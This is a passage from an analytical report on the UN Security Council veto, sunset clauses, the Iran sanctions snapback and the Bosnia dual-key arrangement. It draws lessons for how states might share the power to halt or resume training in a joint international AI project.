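The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter requires nine votes for any substantive decision, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member that dislikes a draft but can tolerate it usually abstains, which does not count as a veto. Procedural decisions also need nine votes,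 but no member can block them alone.

One permanent member can therefore block sanctions, a peacekeeping mission, the use of force, the admission of a new member state or the choice of a Secretary-General. It can also block any amendment of the Charter, including one to abolish the veto, because all five permanent members must ratify amendments. The Charter requires a state to abstain when it is a party to a dispute that the Council is trying to settle peacefully, but this rule doesn't cover votes on sanctions or force. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) treats it as a rule that needs to be revived.

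A permanent member's no vote counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed, according to the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015). Using this definition, Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes of 264 drafts and amendments through the end of 2025. In 2026, Russia vetoed at least three more drafts, and China joined it on two.

| State | Vetoes to the end of 2025 | Known vetoes in 2026, to early November | Total |
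|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 155 | 3 | 158 |
| United States | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Two more vetoes, in private votes on the Secretary-General, bring the total to 325. The UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library lists fewer vetoes because it omits some vetoed amendments.

The Soviet Union used dozens of its early vetoes to keep out new member states. The US cast its first veto in 1970 and has mostly used its vetoes to protect Israel. France and the UK have not vetoed anything since December 1989. Vetoes blocked about 1.2 draft resolutions a year from 1990 to 2014 and 3.7 a year from 2015 to 2024.

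### Why the founders accepted it

The Security Council's predecessor, the League of Nations Council, required unanimity, so any member could block action. In 1945 the great powers wanted to restrict this right to themselves. They argued that they could not be expected to accept a duty to keep the peace under decisions they had opposed, especially when enforcement might involve their own armies.

Many smaller states objected that the veto violated the equality of states and that a fixed list of great powers would become outdated, but they had little bargaining power. Tom Connally, a US senator at the founding conference in San Francisco, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they "tore up the Charter", and he then tore up his copy.

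The main defence of the veto is still that it keeps the great powers in the UN. The US never joined the League of Nations, and Japan left after the League's Assembly condemned its seizure of Manchuria in a 1933 vote in which Japan's own vote did not count. The UN's permanent members have never faced a binding Council decision that they voted against, and all five are still members. This is decent evidence for the defence, although they may also have stayed because membership carries few burdens and brings prestige.

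The same argument applies to a shared AI project. The US and China would be more likely to join if each could stop the others from using the project against it. But a state can remain a member of an institution and still prevent it from doing its job.

### Two years of votes on Gaza

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel began a war in Gaza. Over the next two years, permanent members vetoed eight draft resolutions about the war. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025) records the votes.

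| Date | Main content of the draft | Vetoed by | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Pauses in the fighting to let in aid | US | 12, 1, 2 |
| 25 October 2023 | American text on pauses and Israel's right to self-defence | China, Russia | 10, 3, 2 |
| 8 December 2023 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | US | 13, 1, 1 |
| 20 February 2024 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | US | 13, 1, 1 |
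| 22 March 2024 | American text linking a ceasefire to the release of hostages | China, Russia | 11, 3, 1 |
| 20 November 2024 | Permanent ceasefire and release of hostages | US | 14, 1, 0 |
| 4 June 2025 | Permanent ceasefire and more aid | US | 14, 1, 0 |
| 18 September 2025 | Permanent ceasefire and more aid | US | 14, 1, 0 |

The US also vetoed a Russian amendment in December 2023. It argued at various times that the drafts ignored Israel's right to defend itself, or would leave Hamas in power without freeing the hostages. In the last three votes, every other Council member, including the closest US allies, voted the other way.

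It is hard to know how much difference the vetoes made. On 25 March 2024, the US abstained and the Council demanded a ceasefire for the rest of Ramadan, but the fighting continued. A Council demand has little effect if nobody enforces it, and the US was the state best placed to put pressure on Israel, so a ceasefire probably depended on American policy with or without a veto.

The prospect of a veto also influences drafts before anyone votes. In the spring of 2026, Iran was blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil, during a war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Hormuz ahead of Trump's deadline* describes how Bahrain's draft resolution changed. The first version authorised countries to use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, which in UN language includes military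 force. China, France and Russia objected, so the next version authorised only defensive means. The last version dropped the authorisation and only encouraged states to coordinate the defence of shipping. Russia and China still vetoed it on 7 April, though by then it was probably too weak to affect the war.

Counts of vetoes therefore understate the veto's influence. They leave out drafts that sponsors weakened or never put to a vote because a permanent member had threatened to block them. Diplomats call such a threat a pocket veto.

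### Stopping as the default

The Council's default is usually inaction. Unless it adopts a resolution, there are no UN sanctions, no peacekeepers and no UN authority to use force, so a veto in an emergency lets the emergency continue. Under the pure stop-and-proceed rule for AI, by contrast, scaling stops by default.

The Council's failures in Gaza and elsewhere are therefore poor evidence that letting one state halt a training run would be dangerous. They are better evidence against letting one state block a halt, which the US or China could probably do under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

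They also bear on emergencies that require an AI project to act. Suppose hackers have found a way to make the project's deployed model attack hospital computers, and engineers have written a patch. If all nine members must approve every change to the model, a single refusal leaves the dangerous version running. A rule that prevents risky training can also block urgent repairs, so urgent safeguards need a lower approval threshold than scaling up does.

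Another difference is what the refusing state loses. The US gave up nothing by vetoing a ceasefire resolution on Gaza. A state that halts a shared training run loses its share of the benefits, so it should be more careful about refusing, unless it has a rival programme at home.

The Council's experience is more directly relevant to how members respond when they are blocked. In 1999, NATO members expected Russia and perhaps China to veto military action over Kosovo, so NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation. States that could not get consent for a larger model might similarly train one outside the project. The danger that the halt was meant to prevent would then remain, without shared oversight.

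The weakening of Bahrain's draft also has a parallel in AI projects. If a proposal needed every member's signature, members might remove its safeguards to win over the last state, or add safeguards if that state wanted them.

### Sanctions that one state could keep in force

Once the Council has imposed a measure with no end date, the default is for that measure to continue. In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and set no end date. In April 1991, after the war, it decided that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

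The Council could agree to this only by a vote, and any permanent member could veto it. In 1993, the legal scholar David Caron called this power the reverse veto.

By the mid-1990s, France and Russia wanted to relax the sanctions on Iraq, but the US and the UK did not. Ordinary Iraqis suffered badly. The Council let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but the sanctions lasted until May 2003. By then the US had overthrown the Iraqi government and wanted the sanctions lifted.

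American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpiles in 1991. If they were right, the embargo continued for more than a decade after much of its official justification was gone. Iraq had also hidden documents and obstructed UN inspectors, so the American and British governments had some reason to doubt that it had disarmed. They might have kept the sanctions even without that doubt, because both wanted Saddam Hussein out of power and disarmament would not have removed him.

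An AI halt with no end date could fail in the same way. The members might agree to stop until someone shows that larger models are safe, but safety is at least as hard to prove as the absence of weapons. A state could then keep the halt in place because it doubts the evidence, or only because it benefits from the halt.

### The price of an end date

One answer to the reverse veto is a sunset clause. Around 2000, the Council began to put end dates on many of its new sanctions, as it already did for most peacekeeping missions, to avoid repeating its experience with Iraq. An end date prevents any single state from keeping a measure going, but it also lets any permanent member end one by vetoing its renewal.

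| If the members disagree | No end date | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the measure | It continues | It ends |
| Which permanent member has the advantage | One that wants to keep it | One that wants to end it |
| Example | Iraq sanctions | Aid to Syria |

Syria is an example of the harm this can do. In July 2014, during the civil war, the Council let the UN bring aid into rebel-held areas across Syria's borders without the government's permission. The mandate had an end date, and the Council renewed it without a veto until 2019. Russia, which supported the Syrian government, preferred all aid to go through Damascus. It could push for this at every renewal, because the mandate would expire if the members could not agree.

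Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the UN's mandate for cross-border aid to Syria in December 2019 and two more in July 2020, although 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for each one. After each round, the other members accepted fewer border crossings to keep some of the aid moving. The UN could use four crossings until January 2020, then two, and only one from that July. Russia vetoed another renewal in July 2022, and the Council then agreed to a shorter one. On 11 July 2023, Russia vetoed the last attempt, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the mandate ended.

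The UN continued to deliver aid, but with the consent of the Syrian government, which the mandate had been meant to make unnecessary. In each of these votes, thirteen of the fifteen members had wanted the mandate to continue. Their position would have been much stronger if the 2014 resolution had stayed in force until the Council voted to end it, because Russia would then have needed their agreement to end it.

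Russia also ended the UN's sanctions on Mali by vetoing their renewal in August 2023. In March 2024, it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The panel had a sunset clause but the sanctions did not, so the sanctions are still in force without the UN's experts monitoring them. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), Russia and China blocked a similar panel for Iran in September 2026, and the UK compared the two cases. An AI agreement could avoid leaving its limits unmonitored by making the inspectors' mandate last at least as long as the limits.

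A renewal can also fail when nobody has proposed ending the measure immediately. The UN had kept a peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara since 1991, and its mandate was due to expire on 31 October 2026. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, describes the votes on two drafts the day before. The American draft would have supported Moroccan sovereignty, ended the mission in April 2027 and replaced it with a political one. The Russian draft would have extended the existing mission for a year. Russia vetoed the American draft, which had 11 votes in favour according to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*. The Russian draft got three. Both drafts would have kept the mission going for at least six months, but because the Council adopted neither, the mandate expired the next day.

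Renewals also give veto holders a convenient source of leverage. In February 1999, China vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Macedonia, which was there to keep wars elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia from spreading. China said the country was now stable, but Macedonia had recognised Taiwan a month earlier, and most observers thought this was the real reason. Fighting broke out in Macedonia two years later, though the mission might not have prevented it.

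For an AI halt, the choice depends on whether the members are more worried about one state prolonging a needless halt or about one state restarting dangerous work by waiting for the halt to expire, as Finke's five-year limits would allow.

A halt that lasted until ended by a supermajority vote that no member could veto would avoid both problems. If the Council had imposed the Iraq sanctions on those terms, the US and the UK would have needed to persuade other members to keep them. But the permanent members might never have agreed to impose sanctions if they could lose control of them.

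### The Baruch Plan

The US proposed removing part of the veto as early as June 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous use of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other uses. Once the system was working, the US would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

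Under Baruch's proposal, a state that broke the rules would face certain punishment, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect itself or an ally. He did not propose to change the veto on other subjects, but he considered this exception essential because otherwise the five states most able to build bombs would be immune from punishment.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months, with controls to follow. He rejected any exception to the veto. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, and most members of the commission were friendly to the US. Without a Soviet veto, an American-led majority could have voted to punish the Soviet Union while the US still had bombs.

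At the end of December 1946, the commission approved the plan's main points by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved very little because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

It is doubtful that the veto clause wrecked the plan. The Soviet government was already working on a bomb, and it objected just as strongly to foreign inspectors and to the order of the plan's steps. Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee had prepared an earlier version of the plan, thought the clause was unnecessary because if a great power seized the atomic plants on its territory, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule would make little difference.

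This is also a reasonable objection to relying on punishment in an AI treaty. A rule without a veto could still help with smaller violations, such as a hidden cluster of chips, where the alternative is a long argument rather than a war. Timing is the harder problem, because the state that is behind is asked to give up its protection while the leader keeps its advantage. It therefore has reason to want the leader to move first.

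### Attempts to limit the veto

The General Assembly first tried to work around the veto during the Korean War. In June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, which let the other members authorise the defence of South Korea. The Soviet Union returned in August and could veto any further action. In November, the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it meet in an emergency session when a veto keeps the Council from acting. The Assembly can then recommend measures, including the use of force, but it cannot order states to carry them out.

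Two crises in 1956 tested this within a week. On 30 October, Britain and France, which were about to attack Egypt, vetoed resolutions on the Suez crisis. The Assembly then called for a ceasefire and created the first large UN peacekeeping force. British and French troops had left by the end of December. On 4 November, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Hungary, then ignored the Assembly's call to withdraw. The main difference was that the US put heavy financial pressure on Britain over Suez but would not risk a war over Hungary.

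The Assembly has also used emergency sessions for Gaza. In December 2023, four days after an American veto, it voted 153 to 10 to demand a ceasefire, but the vote had no visible effect on the fighting. Uniting for Peace seems to work when a powerful state is ready to back the majority. An AI project's wider membership could likewise call on a lone objector to end a halt, but the call would matter only if the objector needed something from the other members.

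Since April 2022, the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. Liechtenstein led this change, and the US, the UK and France were among its 83 co-sponsors. They may have seen a chance to embarrass Russia, which had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and vetoed a resolution about the invasion. The state that cast the veto can speak early in the debate but does not have to explain itself, though Security Council Report found that every vetoing state had chosen to speak.

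United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), last updated in August 2026, lists 14 such debates, none of which led to a resolution. The debates haven't obviously deterred vetoes either. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. But relations between the great powers were getting worse, and there might have been even more vetoes without the debates. After the Iran veto, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the procedure "cannot substitute" for effective Council action, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

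The requirement to hold a public debate would be easy to copy. A state that halted an AI project would have to hear the other members' objections in public within ten days. This would probably do little to stop a government with a serious grievance, but it might discourage a halt over a petty one.

Other reformers have asked the permanent members to limit their use of the veto. In 2001, a commission set up by Canada suggested that they not veto military action to protect civilians if the majority supported it and their vital interests were not at stake. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the five agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. That year, a group of smaller states also wrote a code of conduct under which any Council member promises not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The UK insisted on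 the word "credible", perhaps because it feared that states would use the code for political ends.

By March 2026, 107 states had supported the French and Mexican declaration and 130 had supported the code. Among the permanent members, only France has supported the declaration, and only France and the UK have signed the code. Neither country had used its veto for a quarter of a century when the proposals appeared, so they gave up little. China, Russia and the US, which cast all the vetoes in that period, have joined neither proposal.

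The smaller states failed to limit the veto in 1945, even though the great powers still needed them to sign the Charter. Limiting it became harder once the Charter was in force, because any binding limit needed the consent of the states it would restrain. The members of an AI project would face the same problem after giving one another the right to halt the project, so they would need to agree on the limits of that right before anyone holds it.

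## The Iran sanctions snapback

In July 2015, before lifting UN sanctions on Iran, the Security Council's permanent members agreed on a way for any one of them to bring the sanctions back, even if the other four objected. They settled the terms of this halt power before anyone held it. Few international rules in actual use come closer to "one can stop, all must agree to continue".

The Council had imposed the sanctions between 2006 and 2010 over Iran's nuclear programme. In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it kept to them. In return, the UN, the EU and the US lifted sanctions. The sanctions relief was therefore the activity that a member could stop, and stopping it meant restoring the sanctions.

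### How the reversed vote works

All fifteen Council members voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which put the deal into effect. Its paragraphs 11 and 12 contain the procedure that diplomats call snapback:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
2. Within thirty days, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft in the first ten days, the Council's president has to.
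3. If the draft gets nine votes and no permanent member vetoes it, relief continues.
4. Otherwise, the six old resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

The drafters had the Security Council vote on continuing Iran's sanctions relief, so that a veto brings the sanctions back. Under the usual procedure, the Council would have voted on restoring the sanctions. Russia or China could then have vetoed the proposal, and Iran would have kept its relief however badly it broke the deal. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme brings attention*, report that some diplomats called the drafters' approach "reversing the power of the veto". They also note that relief can end without a veto if fewer than nine members vote to continue it.

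The reversal also made it easier for the US to lift the sanctions. Without it, the US would have given up its reverse veto over the old sanctions with no sure way to bring them back. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) points out that members are wary of passing a resolution they may be unable to undo. Under Resolution 2231, the US could undo the relief by itself, and President Obama used this to defend the deal to the American public.

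Seven states could give notice: China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and Iran itself. The EU could not, because the paragraph refers to a "participant State". Germany could start the procedure but could not veto the continuation of sanctions relief, because it has no permanent seat.

The deal also has its own procedure for complaints. A commission of all the participants has 15 days to settle a complaint, after which the complaint can go to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board. Galbraith calculates that this procedure takes up to 35 days unless the participants agree to extend it, so at least 65 days would normally pass between a first complaint and the return of sanctions. A state can cancel the snapback by withdrawing its notice during the last 30 days.

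The halt power had a sunset clause. If nobody had used snapback before Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, the old sanctions would have been gone for good. The restored sanctions have no end date, so each permanent member has a reverse veto, meaning it can keep them in place by vetoing any resolution to lift them.

The thirty-day wait would be a serious flaw in an AI agreement. It is tolerable for sanctions, where relief simply continues during the wait, but the 29-day training run in the earlier Shanghai example would have finished before a notice given on its first day took effect. As with the US–China draft, the remedy is to make the pause take effect immediately and hold the vote afterwards.

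### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the US from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. From July 2019, IAEA inspectors found that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. In August 2020, the US notified the Council of Iran's non-performance, more than two years after the US itself stopped participating.

The American ambassador, Craft (2020), argued in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* that the US kept its right of notice after leaving the deal. Paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the US among the "JCPOA participants" (the initials stand for the deal's formal name), and paragraph 11 gives the right of notice to any participant state. The Council could have limited this right to states that were currently participating or keeping their own commitments, but it did not. Only the Council can change its resolutions, so in Craft's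 view no American announcement about the deal could have removed the US from the list.

The remaining participants replied that a state that has left a deal no longer participates in it. The Council's president agreed with them, and the Council never voted on a draft. The US still declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote the same day that he could not act because of the uncertainty. The Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

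Craft's reading of the text is defensible, even though it let a state leave a deal and still enforce it. The larger problem was that the resolution didn't say who would decide whether a notice was valid. The outcome therefore depended on whether the Security Council president would put a draft to a vote and whether UN officials would treat the sanctions as restored. An AI project could avoid this dispute by specifying whether a member that leaves keeps its power to halt, and who rules on a contested notice.

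### The European notice of 2025

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the agreement that gave inspectors their widest access. By 2025, it had exceeded every limit in the nuclear deal, according to France. In June 2025, Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since.

The halt power was also about to expire. Since snapback takes thirty days, a state had to give notice by about 18 September 2025 for the sanctions to return before the resolution expired. France, Germany and the UK gave notice on 28 August. They might have preferred to keep threatening snapback for another year, but by then the power would have expired. If an AI agreement put an end date on a halt power, members might also use it shortly before that date.

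The three governments offered to delay the sanctions by extending the resolution if Iran met three conditions. According to the British representative in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Iran had to resume cooperation with the IAEA, address concerns about its uranium stockpile, and return to serious negotiations.

This use of a halt power was meant to get an agreement carried out, not to win a concession in an unrelated dispute. Inspections and limits on uranium were the main purpose of the deal. The demand for negotiations went somewhat further, because France wanted Iran to talk to the US, which had left the deal and just bombed Iran. In an AI project, a member could similarly halt a training run and offer to let it resume once the host admitted inspectors.

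Galbraith observed in 2015 that whoever holds such a trigger has more bargaining power when the standard for using it is flexible. The standard in Resolution 2231 is very flexible because a state only has to believe that the non-performance is significant.

The threat seems to have had some effect. Iranian and European foreign ministers met twice in the first three weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay*. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo that, according to Russia, covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones. But the agreement did not itself give inspectors access, and the Europeans let the countdown continue.

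The Council voted on the matter twice, and the tally was the same each time.

| Date | Draft resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts, and Guyana and South Korea abstained on both. China and Russia had proposed the six-month extension to allow more time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) summarises the debate. France complained that Iran still would not disclose where about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium was. Russia argued that Iran had made serious progress on the Europeans' conditions. Denmark and Slovenia objected that the extension required nothing specific from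 Iran.

The bargaining's failure is not surprising, because a threat to restore sanctions works best when the other side can comply safely. Iran would have had to reveal within a month where it kept uranium that Israel or the US might bomb next, and the Europeans could not promise that neither country would attack.

Sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Massoud (2025), in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*, lists an arms embargo, limits on developing ballistic missiles, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transferring nuclear technology.

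The result probably depended on the Council voting on whether to continue sanctions relief rather than whether to restore the sanctions. Nine members opposed continued relief. Their nine votes would have been just enough to pass an ordinary resolution restoring the sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

However, relief got only four of the nine votes it needed in 2025, so it would have ended even if no permanent member had a veto. The US attempt in 2020 was much closer to one state overruling everyone else, and the UN did not act on it. This evidence is limited, because the US had also left the deal, but it suggests that even a formal right to halt alone may need some support from other members to have any effect.

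### The legal arguments

Before the notice, the Russian diplomat Polyanskiy (2025) argued in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* that the resolution and the deal form a single binding document, so a state has to complete the deal's complaints procedure before it notifies the Council. The Europeans had used that procedure to complain about Iran in January 2020, and the participants later extended the time limit without setting a new deadline. In Polyanskiy's view, the procedure never really began, because nobody had agreed on how to start counting the time limit and the commission never decided to activate the procedure.

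Britain answered that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance, which fits the wording of paragraph 11. If a complaint needed the commission's consensus to begin, as the Russian objection implies, Iran could have blocked every complaint against itself, because it was a member of the commission. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this after taking such care to get around the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

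Polyanskiy's second objection is that a state that breaks an agreement cannot claim rights under it, for which he cites a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice on South Africa's presence in Namibia. The Europeans did miss the deal's October 2023 date for lifting more of their own sanctions, but Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for four years by then. The paragraph on snapback also contains no condition about the complaining state's own compliance, as Craft pointed out in 2020.

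In its defence, Iran argues that the US broke the deal first. The deal lets a participant treat an unresolved complaint as grounds to stop performing its commitments, and Polyanskiy argues that Iran did this lawfully in May 2019, after complaining for a year. If so, the Europeans were punishing a legitimate response to an American breach. This argument is stronger on fairness than on procedure, because under paragraph 11 only the complaining state's belief matters.

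In 2020, the US relied on the literal text of the resolution, while its opponents objected that it had left the deal. In 2025, the Europeans relied on the text to answer a similar argument from Russia. Their position is consistent because they had never left the deal, but Iran and Russia understandably thought the rules depended on who was complaining.

On balance, the Europeans have the better legal case, although no court has ruled on it. In 2025 the Security Council president put a draft resolution to a vote, which did not happen in 2020, and the UN Secretariat later proposed experts to monitor the restored sanctions.

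Polyanskiy also warned that the sanctions would last indefinitely, because Resolution 2231 provides no way to lift them a second time. He exaggerated in calling this unprecedented, since the Council's sanctions on Iraq had no end date either. An American representative told the Council that diplomacy could still remove the sanctions. Diplomacy could do so only if the US and the other four permanent members agreed.

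### Restored on paper, disputed in practice

Iran, Russia and China never accepted the result. Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void" on 26 September, and the Russian representative insisted that no snapback had happened or would happen. On 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was originally due to expire, the three governments wrote to the Council that the resolution had ended and that Iran's nuclear programme was no longer on the Council's agenda. Most Council members think that the snapback cancelled this expiry and that every UN member must enforce the sanctions.

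The UN has no customs officers or banks, so national governments have to stop the shipments and freeze the money. The EU restored its own sanctions within days of the snapback. The US had been enforcing much broader sanctions since 2018 and has kept adding to them. The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the US targeted two companies it accused of helping Iran evade its sanctions. But Russia and China can trade with Iran on the basis that no UN sanctions exist. According to The National, the UK accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine and of helping Iran evade sanctions.

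The snapback's separate effect is hard to measure. Most of the governments that obey it had sanctions of their own or were willing to restore them, and two that ignore it are among those best able to help Iran. The war that began in 2026 has also done far more damage to Iran's economy and trade than an arms embargo could.

The UN's monitoring has not restarted. The snapback revived a sanctions committee of Council members and a panel of experts to assist it. According to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026), the committee did not meet in its first year because Russia and China blocked it. Council members could not agree on a chair. The Secretariat proposed eight experts in April 2026, and Russia and China rejected all of them. That September, the two countries vetoed the panel's mandate, against 11 votes in favour, which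 ended the panel before it had any members.

The drafters had removed the Russian and Chinese vetoes over whether the sanctions would return, but not over the later decisions needed for monitoring. Sanctions committees normally work by consensus, so one member can block an appointment. Sievers and Daws describe an exception that some committees have occasionally used, in which a decision passes unless the members reject it by consensus. If the drafters had applied this rule to the appointment of the chair and the experts, the panel could probably have started work, though Russia and China might still have denied that it had any legal basis.

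An AI agreement would need the same care. Suppose a treaty let any member restore a limit on training runs, but required every member's consent to appoint the inspectors who check the limit. A government that opposed the limit could block every appointment, leaving the limit formally in force with no one to check it.

### The effect on inspections

Sanctions were meant to return Iran to compliance, and inspections are the clearest sign of whether they have. In September 2026, the American representative told the Council that Iran had still given the IAEA no information about the state of its declared nuclear material and facilities, and had denied the agency access. The agency had last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. France estimated that this was enough for about ten nuclear devices.

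This blackout began with the bombing in June 2025, before the snapback. The snapback did not end the blackout and may have made it harder to end. Iran had already cited the deal's complaints clause to justify ending the deal's extra transparency measures. If Iran abandons the deal altogether, the IAEA will keep its right to inspect nuclear material under an older agreement with no end date. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency would lose its right under the deal to monitor some enrichment-related sites that hold no nuclear material. Iranian officials have also suggested leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would remove the remaining obligations.

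In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. It was the first such referral in twenty years. Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto any new measures the Council considers in response.

A halt of an AI project could face the same problem if the state that had to stop also controlled the data centre. Its government could declare the notice invalid, keep the machines running and shut out the inspectors, and other states could respond only with their own sanctions or force. Chips that lock unless they receive fresh signatures would make this harder, because declaring the notice invalid would not unlock them. But a state that believed the halt was unlawful would feel entitled to break the lock if it could.

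Governments that accept a halt can at least share what they know. After the September veto, France began considering how to ensure that governments enforce the sanctions. According to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), one option was a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea, that would include France, Germany, the UK and the US. Russia and China could not veto such a team, but they would have little reason to cooperate with it, and it could not make Iran open its nuclear sites.

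## Two keys for NATO air strikes in Bosnia

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica in six days, much less than the thirty days the Iran snapback gave governments to decide. The Dutch peacekeepers there repeatedly asked for NATO air support during the assault. Under an arrangement known as the dual key, NATO could attack only if it and the UN both agreed, so either organisation could prevent an attack. This makes the case a good test of how much harm a joint consent rule can do when waiting is dangerous.

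The Bosnian war began in April 1992. The following year, the Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places safe areas and told its peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, to deter attacks on them. The peacekeepers were lightly armed and relied heavily on the threat of NATO aircraft. The most detailed UN account of what went wrong is the *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). Its author, Kofi Annan, had been in charge of UN peacekeeping during the war, so it is a participant's account, although he criticises both the UN and himself.

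### Who held the keys

Under the arrangement of August 1993, the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, each air strike needed the agreement of the UN Force Commander and the head of NATO's Southern Command. Air strikes could hit distant targets for a wider military or political purpose. Close air support, which was more limited, protected peacekeepers under attack. UN approval for close air support came from Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative.

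By 1995, a request from Srebrenica went from the Dutch battalion commander to a regional headquarters in Tuzla, then to UNPROFOR's headquarters in Sarajevo, and then to Zagreb, where it needed the support of the Force Commander, Bernard Janvier, and of Akashi. The two keys therefore involved at least five approvals, four of them inside the UN. If each approver independently said yes to 80% of justified requests, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, would succeed, compared with 64% if the UN and NATO each had one approver.

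UNPROFOR first requested air support in March 1994, when a Serb tank was firing close to French peacekeepers in Bihać, but the approvals took so long that no aircraft attacked it. The system worked better a month later at Goražde, where American aircraft destroyed an artillery command post and the Serb bombardment stopped until the next day.

NATO sometimes refused strikes too. After a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft at Goražde, NATO's southern commander said he would approve no more attacks on small battlefield targets. The need for joint consent could also weaken an attack without preventing it. In November 1994, NATO wanted to disable a Serb-held airfield, but UNPROFOR would agree only to bombing the runway, which spared the aircraft that had been attacking Bihać.

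### Six days at Srebrenica

The United Nations report reconstructs the requests for close air support from military records and interviews.

| Date and time | Reason for the request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July, between 13:00 and 14:00 | A Serb tank fires at a Dutch observation post | Tuzla approves, Sarajevo discourages it |
| 8 July, early afternoon | Serb forces attack the same post | Sarajevo prefers to withdraw the soldiers, and the post falls |
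| 9 July, evening | Sarajevo prepares for an attack on a new Dutch blocking position | Zagreb keeps the request ready and warns the Serbs |
| 10 July, around 19:00 | Serb infantry approach the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approve, Janvier waits until morning |
| 11 July, 07:45 | The air strikes the Dutch expected have not come | Staff in Sarajevo do not recall receiving it |
| 11 July, about 10:00 | Another Dutch request reaches Sarajevo | Sarajevo asks for more targets, and Akashi approves at 12:17 |

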